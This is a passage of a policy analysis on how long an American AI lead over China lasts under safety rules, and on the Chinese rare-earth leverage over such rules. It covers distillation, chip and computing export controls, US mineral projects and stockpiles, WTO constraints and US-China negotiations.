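If the lead is six months and the government requires a test that delays development once, by two months, the lead falls to four months. If training of the next model continues during the test, only the lead in publicly released models falls, and the research lead stays close to six months.

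A rule that slows progress permanently costs more over time. If developers make a tenth less progress, they achieve 10.8 months' worth in a year and lose 1.2 months of their lead. After *t* years the lead is

6 − 1.2 × *t*

and it reaches zero after five years, provided the rival's pace stays constant. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Assumption | Lead lost each year | Six-month lead lasts |
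|---|---|---|
| Rule slows progress by a tenth | 1.2 months | 5 years |
| Same rule, after a one-off two-month delay | 1.2 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Same rule, and the rival was already gaining a month a year | 2.2 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Same rule, and half of the rival's progress depends on the leader's | 0.6 months | 10 years |
| Rule slows progress by 1.5 per cent | 0.18 months | 33 years |

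These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured how much a safety rule slows progress. A slowdown of a tenth is probably far too high for the laws now in force. The 1.5 per cent in the last row is the rough share of one training budget that compliance might take, not a measured slowdown. How long a lead lasts also depends on its initial size. A lead of 1.5 months, the shortest estimate, would last only 15 months if a rule slowed progress by a tenth.

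The rival's pace will not stay constant either. In hacking, the gap that UK AISI measured narrowed by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026, even though no safety rule was slowing American companies, then held steady until December. AI may also speed up AI research. If it doubles the pace of progress, a six-month lead will represent twice as much ability as it does now, and each month of delay will give up twice as much ability.

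A Chinese developer that learns from American models will slow down when American progress slows. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore separate China's own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, training environments bought from American suppliers and the copying of American models. The more Chinese progress depends on these American sources, the longer the American lead lasts during a slowdown. tilmanr and Schaeffer think copying deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

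### What the restrictions are doing to Chinese developers

Distillation, the usual way to copy a model, can mean training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers or having the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to prevent both. A company can close accounts that send a suspicious number of questions, or hide its model's reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy.

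Defences against distillation seem to be working. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because these defences had become more effective, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. The company then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter said the new American rule on remote computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

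The rule cannot have caused the missed date, since it took effect only on 19 November. The model's size may be another cause, as GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai updated and released that month as GLM-5.4.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing abroad. Kimi K4 would then appear around the middle of 2027, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). If each new Moonshot model is four months behind the best American one at release, and releases come every six months, the gap grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. With releases every 12 months, it would grow to 16 months and average ten. China's overall gap would grow less, because other developers release models in between. *Beijing’s AI ambitions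 are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

Both forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February to get licences, and nobody knows how strictly officials will enforce the rule.

Much depends on enforcement, because rented computing had become a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times. Assuming China's computing power doubled every year, losing a third of it would set the country back about seven months, and losing the smuggled chips as well would set it back almost nine.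 The delay to its models could be shorter, since developers can find ways to use fewer chips.

Kimi K3 may illustrate the full argument about minerals and safety. According to Cornelißen, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the model's development. Washington may have delayed action against Megaspeed, which rented out such chips, until November 2026 because it feared escalation. If it had closed this route a year earlier, Kimi K3 would probably have been weaker or arrived later. But nobody has shown that Moonshot, the model's developer, rented from Megaspeed, and Nvidia's influence may also explain the delay.

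There is less evidence that a shrinking lead has prevented any safety rule in the United States. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. California and New York passed their laws on frontier developers in 2025, towards the end of that period. Legislators were probably reacting more to the models' growing capabilities than to the lead. Congress has not passed such a law, and David Sacks's warning that "every month counts" may have more influence there.

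### Self-sufficiency and adaptation

Critics, including Triolo, argue that the controls push China to build its own chips and so weaken the lead they are meant to protect. A 2025 commentary in Gulf Times quotes Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, calling trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

The controls probably did increase Chinese investment, although Beijing had launched a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028, because Nvidia is growing faster and the controls limit Huawei's options for making better chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity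 of the world's largest. China may eventually become self-sufficient, but a six-month lead depends on what it can produce in the next few years.

The *Gulf Times* commentary also argues for selling China more chips, because China would find it harder to withhold rare earths if it depended on American technology. In 2025, however, China announced its widest rare-earth controls three months after Washington again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. This is evidence against the argument but not a full test of it, because the H20 was a weak chip.

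A stronger objection is that Chinese developers adapt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers can now improve models through better algorithms and design as well as more chips, and cites DeepSeek's strong, cheap models. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 may be a newer example. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

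Some of this adaptation still relies on American technology. Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Google and Meta could close that route too. American developers can also adopt the efficient designs that Chinese companies publish, and they have more chips to run them on. Adaptation has therefore kept Chinese developers only a few months behind, but it has not put them ahead on the broadest measures.

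The Decoder, a news site, suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did worse in hacking tests than its general scores implied. American models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave little to copy. But Kimi K3.1 Pro closed much of that gap within three months.

### Who would spend the lead on safety

A country could protect its lead and use it only to go faster. Triolo writes that Anthropic and Amodei have justified export controls partly by arguing that "democratic AI" must triumph over "autocratic AI". Someone who expects the winner of the race to gain a decisive advantage has little reason to delay for months of testing, however large the lead.

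Competition between American companies makes this worse. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 30 days later. scaling01 found that the two companies were improving along almost the same path on the Artificial Analysis index. A company that stopped alone for two months could therefore fall behind its American rival, even though the United States would still be ahead of China. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic kept working.

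A national lead therefore helps safety mainly when a rule binds all American developers. The rule could be a law or the kind of agreement among companies that tilmanr and Schaeffer want. Developers have spent some time and computing on safety without such a rule, but OpenAI paused after accidents and under its own safety framework. Nothing suggests that it paused because it felt comfortably ahead of China.

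### Agreements with Beijing

If the United States and China both slowed down by a tenth, neither would gain on the other and the lead would matter less. Chip controls could make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Chinese leaders who believe that Washington wants to hold their country back may suspect that American safety proposals have the same purpose. A country that is behind also has reason to refuse a joint pause that would keep it behind. Triolo wants the United States to combine competition with cooperation on standards and AI governance.

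So far the two governments have kept the disputes separate. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks despite the remote-computing rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was trying to prevent the AI dispute from spreading to other issues. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties in 1972 despite American limits on computer exports to the Soviets. But those treaties limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, whereas an AI pause would require China to accept second place.

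Chip controls could also make Beijing more willing to negotiate. A developer that can release only one major model a year gives up less by agreeing to slow down than one that releases two. This is speculation, and China has reacted to American policy in the opposite way before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. It could break off AI safety talks in the same way whenever Washington tightened a chip rule.

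## Ways to reduce the constraint

In the decision rule B > C + p × L, new refineries and stockpiles reduce L, the loss that a cut-off would cause. A government can also reduce p, the chance of retaliation, by writing its rules differently or by negotiating. The United States has put most of its money into reducing L. CSIS argues that China's rare earth controls have repeatedly limited American use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls, and that new supply would remove this limit.

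### Money and output

CSIS reports that the US government had committed more than $7.3 billion to rare earth projects by spring 2026, but the deals it describes add up to about $7.1 billion. About $5.3 billion of that is in letters of intent, which outline the financing an agency may offer without yet binding it to pay.

The deal that has produced the most so far is the Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California. The Pentagon bought $400 million of the company's shares, lent it $150 million and promised to buy the entire output of the company's next magnet factory, called 10X, for ten years. It also guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, two light rare earths that make up about 30 per cent of a typical magnet. Two banks then provided another $1 billion.

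When the market price is below $110 a kilogram, the government pays MP roughly the difference. MP Materials (2026) reported $42.3 million of this income for the first quarter, or about $42 for each kilogram of the 1,006 tonnes it sold. Prices then rose. Griffin (2026) reports in *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that the company expects about $100 a kilogram from buyers and $8 from the government in the fourth quarter.

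China has some influence over the cost of this guarantee. Sanderson notes that the guarantee relies on prices from Asian Metal, a Beijing company, and that China can push prices down by raising its production quotas. If the price fell to $60, the government would owe $50 a kilogram on about 4,000 tonnes a year, or $200 million a year. That is far less than the 1.5 per cent of GDP that Bogmans and colleagues estimate the United States would lose in the first year of a severe cut-off.

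A price floor does more damage when buyers pay for it. In February 2026 the United States asked 54 countries to consider a joint floor, which it would enforce with tariffs. Rhodium Group warns that this would raise costs for magnet makers and carmakers, who would lose sales to Chinese rivals. Rare earths make up around 40 per cent of a magnet's cost, so raising their price from $70 to $110 a kilogram would raise the magnet's cost by more than a fifth. Chinese magnet makers already pay about 13 per cent less than foreign ones for raw materials, because they get a tax refund when they export. Rhodium Group recommends rebates for manufacturers covered by any such scheme.

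MP produced 1,018 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium in the third quarter of 2026, 41 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate, a year's output would be enough for roughly 10,000 tonnes of magnets after processing losses. The United States directly imports only about 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year, although many more arrive inside motors and finished goods.

Light rare earths are therefore no longer the tightest part of the American supply chain, as metal-making and magnet factories are further behind. According to Sanderson, Less Common Metals, in England, is the only proven producer outside China of both light and heavy magnet metals at scale. Its owner, USA Rare Earth, has been on China's control list since June. MP expected to ship its first saleable magnets to General Motors in the last quarter of 2026, with modest sales until the second half of 2027. The 10X factory is due to start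 up in late 2028.

Companies have announced plans for up to 50,000 tonnes of American magnet capacity by 2030, more than 16 times current direct imports. They will probably not build most of it. MP Materials chief executive Jim Litinsky said that most of the rare earth projects now seeking investors would not work "at virtually any price" (Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025)). His company competes with those projects, but the gap between announced capacity and demand supports his claim.

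The Pentagon faces an early test on 1 January 2027, when a ban on Chinese rare earth magnets in American weapons takes effect. An aerospace industry group said contractors could not manage without waivers, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). The civilian economy is further from replacing Chinese supply. In 2025 Mountain Pass supplied a third of the rare earth compounds and metals used in the United States, and China supplied nearly half.

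The dates in the table are estimates, based where possible on the companies' own schedules, which often slip.

| Measure | Public money | Result by late 2026 | When it might cover a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining light rare earths | $550 million for MP, plus the price guarantee | About 1,000 tonnes a quarter | Now, for the magnets that American factories can make |
| Refining heavy rare earths | Includes part of the MP money | MP's first equipment running; Lynas producing in Malaysia | Part of demand from 2027, with no date for the rest |
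| Magnet factories | $620 million loan for Vulcan Elements; purchase guarantee for 10X | First MP shipments due | 2028 to 2030 for some uses |
| Project Vault stockpile | Loan of up to $10 billion | Still choosing its first borrowers in October | No published date |
| Recycling | $92 million letter of intent for a Texas plant | Recyclers collect fewer than 5 per cent of old magnets | After 2030 |
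| Mines and refineries abroad | About $3.1 billion in letters of intent, plus $565 million for a Brazilian mine | Little new output | End of the decade at the earliest |

### Why heavy rare earths and gallium take longer

Heavy and light rare earths occur in the same ores, but in very different amounts. In bastnaesite, the main ore mineral at Mountain Pass, neodymium makes up about 12 per cent of the rare earth content on average, while dysprosium and terbium together make up 0.046 per cent. MP mined 12,983 tonnes of rare earth oxides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 52,000 tonnes a year. If its ore matches the average, the mine yields

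52,000 × 0.00046 ≈ 24 tonnes

of dysprosium and terbium a year. The company's target is 200 tonnes, so it will have to buy most of the raw material elsewhere or draw on its stock of heavy concentrate. The best sources are clays, which miners dig mostly in Myanmar and southern China. Malaysia has large deposits too.

Refiners need hundreds of chemical stages to separate some rare earths. MP Materials' first heavy rare earth equipment began running in the autumn, and the company's chief operating officer warned that a minor fault can set work back several weeks. The company does not expect to produce samarium or gadolinium until the first half of 2028.

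Recovering gallium is a simpler engineering problem because existing alumina refineries could do it. But a refinery earns very little from gallium, so managers have no reason to buy the equipment unless someone guarantees a price for years. In October 2025 the US government promised to invest in a plant in Western Australia designed to make 100 tonnes a year, which would be more than a tenth of world output.

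### Stockpiles

A stockpile helps sooner than a refinery. Project Vault, which the Trump administration announced early in 2026, is the largest attempt to build a stockpile. It is a public-private company rather than a government reserve. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American trade, approved a loan of up to $10 billion for the project, and private investors are to add about $2 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *Critical Minerals Project Vault and the New US Critical Minerals Playbook* (2026).

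In September the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion to buying and storing minerals for Project Vault, according to *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026). This was probably not extra money, since the Export-Import Bank put up the $500 million for Glencore's part, according to *Glencore joins US critical minerals reserve in $500m EXIM deal* (Peyper, 2026). In mid-October the company that runs Vault was still choosing its first dozen or so manufacturers, which together would borrow up to $1 billion to buy materials, according to *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (金融界, 2026).

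Finding metal to buy is a bigger obstacle to a rare earth stockpile than money. Vault's budget is more than sixty times what American makers of light trucks spent on rare earths and magnets in 2017, although it has to cover many other minerals. Aerospace companies fear that Vault will bid against them and raise prices, while the bank calls it a "shock absorber". According to CSIS's *Project Vault*, the company may buy some materials from China when there is no other large source. Chinese officials could then slow the stockpiling of the controlled metals by delaying licences.

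### Recycling, substitutes and allies

Recycling depends on how many old motors people scrap, so it grows slowly. Companies can reduce their use of heavy rare earths sooner, and Chinese magnet makers are doing so too, but Sanderson expects physical limits in some uses. He also thinks the cheap Chinese magnets in small motors, such as those that adjust car seats, will be hard to replace.

Agreements with allies add suppliers that the United States cannot create at home. Malaysia has promised not to ban or limit rare earth exports to the United States, and the US government has promised to buy oxides from the Australian company Lynas at no less than $110 a kilogram. Lynas refines much of its output in Malaysia, and in May 2025 it became the first company outside China to make dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities there. But new commitments by the US International Development Finance Corporation,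 which lends for projects in other countries, fell from nearly $12 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $3.5 billion the next year, according to FDD.

### Japan after 2010

When China halted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, it supplied roughly 90 per cent of Japan's rare earth imports. That share fell to around 60 per cent in Japan's best years, but was back at about 76 per cent in January 2026. One month may be unrepresentative, especially one in which China imposed new controls on Japan. Even so, the lasting reduction in China's share over 15 years was somewhere between 14 and 30 percentage points.

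Japan's effort to find other suppliers was cheap. Between 2011 and 2025 the state minerals agency, JOGMEC, committed about $525 million to foreign rare earth projects, according to a list Sanderson compiled. Nearly half of it went to Lynas in 2011, for light rare earths. JOGMEC did not invest in heavy rare earths at Lynas until 2023, and Lynas produced dysprosium two years later. Much of the delay in getting heavy rare earths therefore came before anyone invested in producing them. But a country without an existing mine and refinery would need more than two years.

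In March 2026 Lynas agreed to supply Japan with 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year, at a minimum of $110 a kilogram, and up to 75 per cent of Lynas's heavy rare earth oxides. Japan still depends on China for high-purity dysprosium and terbium, but has some protection from its government-backed reserves of critical materials, which should last for months.

### Rules that provoke less retaliation

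A government that worries about dangerous AI models can test every model on its market or ban those from particular companies or countries. Beijing would find it harder to call a general test an attack on China, and a Chinese developer could keep its customers by passing. Suppose a ban carried a 10 per cent chance of a mineral cut-off and a general test only 1 per cent. With the invented loss of $42 billion from the earlier example, the test would save

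(0.10 − 0.01) × 42 ≈ $3.8 billion

in expected losses. The government should prefer the test if the protection it gives up, plus any extra cost to its own companies, is worth less than that.

A country that relies on testing gives up protection against a maker it does not trust. Testers find only the faults they look for. CrowdStrike discovered the extra security flaws in DeepSeek's code by raising subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which an ordinary safety test might never include. Testing also cannot stop a developer from later giving its users' data to its government.

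A rule that treats all countries alike can still anger one of them, as the American objections to the EU's AI Act showed.

Rules for government purchases carry the least risk of retaliation, and China has responded to bans on DeepSeek in public offices only with protests. These rules leave banks, hospitals and criminals free to use the same models, so they protect state secrets much better than they protect the public. They can also affect products sold to the public if software companies prefer to sell one version to everyone, including the government. A ban across the whole market would protect more people but give Beijing more reason to retaliate.

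If countries act jointly, retaliation would hurt China more, because its magnet makers would lose customers in America, Europe and Japan at once. But Beijing could single out one member. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there under its own name in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed foreign companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. The EU has since adopted a law that lets it retaliate on behalf of a member, but the European Commission may take four months just to examine a case, and many carmakers would have run out of magnets by then.

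Joint rules come later than national ones and are often weaker. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment followed the American ones by about nine months. Rhodium Group expects cooperation to get harder as it moves from mines to finished products, because rich countries compete with each other in cars and electronics.

### What trade law allows

WTO rules favour general safety tests. A government may set safety requirements for imported products if it treats foreign and domestic goods alike and restricts trade no more than it needs to. A test for all talking toys would easily meet these conditions, but a ban on Chinese toys would need an exception. The exceptions cover measures that protect life and health, and measures that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security, such as during an international emergency. Governments have more freedom over their own purchases,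 since the WTO's purchasing agreement protects only the countries that have joined it, and China has not.

Some trade agreements could obstruct AI testing more directly. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from requiring a company to hand over its source code as a condition of selling software, except in a specific investigation or inspection. Examining every model's code before release would likely conflict with that clause. Testing models without access to their source code would avoid this problem.

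Trade law restrains governments much less in practice. In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the American claim that national security justified tariffs on steel. The United States kept the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's appellate body, which could not hear the case because Washington had blocked the appointment of its members. China filed a WTO complaint about American chip export controls that year, but its licensing of mineral exports has put far more pressure on Washington.

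Even a successful WTO case can come too late. China ended its rare earth export quotas in early 2015, almost three years after the United States, the EU and Japan complained. Trade law is still useful to a government that writes a neutral rule, because allies can adopt such a rule more easily and Beijing has a weaker excuse to retaliate.

### Summits and common limits

A government can also try to keep safety rules out of trade talks. The United States kept its main chip controls out of the London talks in June 2025, at the worst point of the magnet shortage, but failed to do the same for the H20 chip a few weeks later.

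How easily a government can trade away a rule may depend partly on who can lift it. A commerce secretary can allow a chip export by granting a licence. Congress wrote the TikTok law, but the president declined to enforce it and then bargained over the app's sale. A president would find it harder to trade away California's SB 53, because he does not enforce it and would need Congress or the courts to remove it. Governments that want their own rules left alone also weaken their case when they bargain over other countries' rules, as Washington did when it linked steel tariffs to the EU's digital laws.

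Shared limits on AI have a modest precedent. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

The 2026 summits give some reason for optimism. Trump and Xi reached an agreement on nuclear risks in Shenzhen despite the dispute over remote computing, but none of their meetings produced a shared limit on AI development. An agreement to report serious accidents, or to test whether models can help with biological weapons, would be easier to reach than a cap on computing power, because it would not lock China into second place. Each government could apply it to its own developers, although neither could easily check what the other's laboratories do in private.

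### Does bargaining invite more threats?

Critics of these negotiations, including Geoffrey Gertz after the London talks, argue that each concession encourages a rival to threaten again. Events soon gave this objection some support. Four months after Washington agreed to lift export controls in return for minerals, China announced much wider mineral controls and obtained the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

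The evidence from the truce is less clear. Beijing punished particular companies but did not cut off general supplies again. If concessions always encouraged new threats, one would expect China to have pressed its advantage then, though Xi's political calendar may explain why he waited. Refusing to bargain also does harm, since the factories stay closed while the government proves its resolve.

The terms of a concession can limit the damage it does. The United States and China suspended their 2025 measures for a fixed period instead of repealing them, so each could reinstate its own if the other broke the deal. Trading a safety rule for soybeans or magnets would do more harm, because other countries would doubt that the rule had ever been about safety. That doubt would also make the rule harder to defend before a WTO panel.

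A concession also gives the government time, and its value depends on how the government uses that time. In the first year of the truce, the United States raised its output of light rare earths and started to separate heavy ones. But two weeks before that year ended, Project Vault, which could have protected factories soonest, had not yet chosen its first borrowers.
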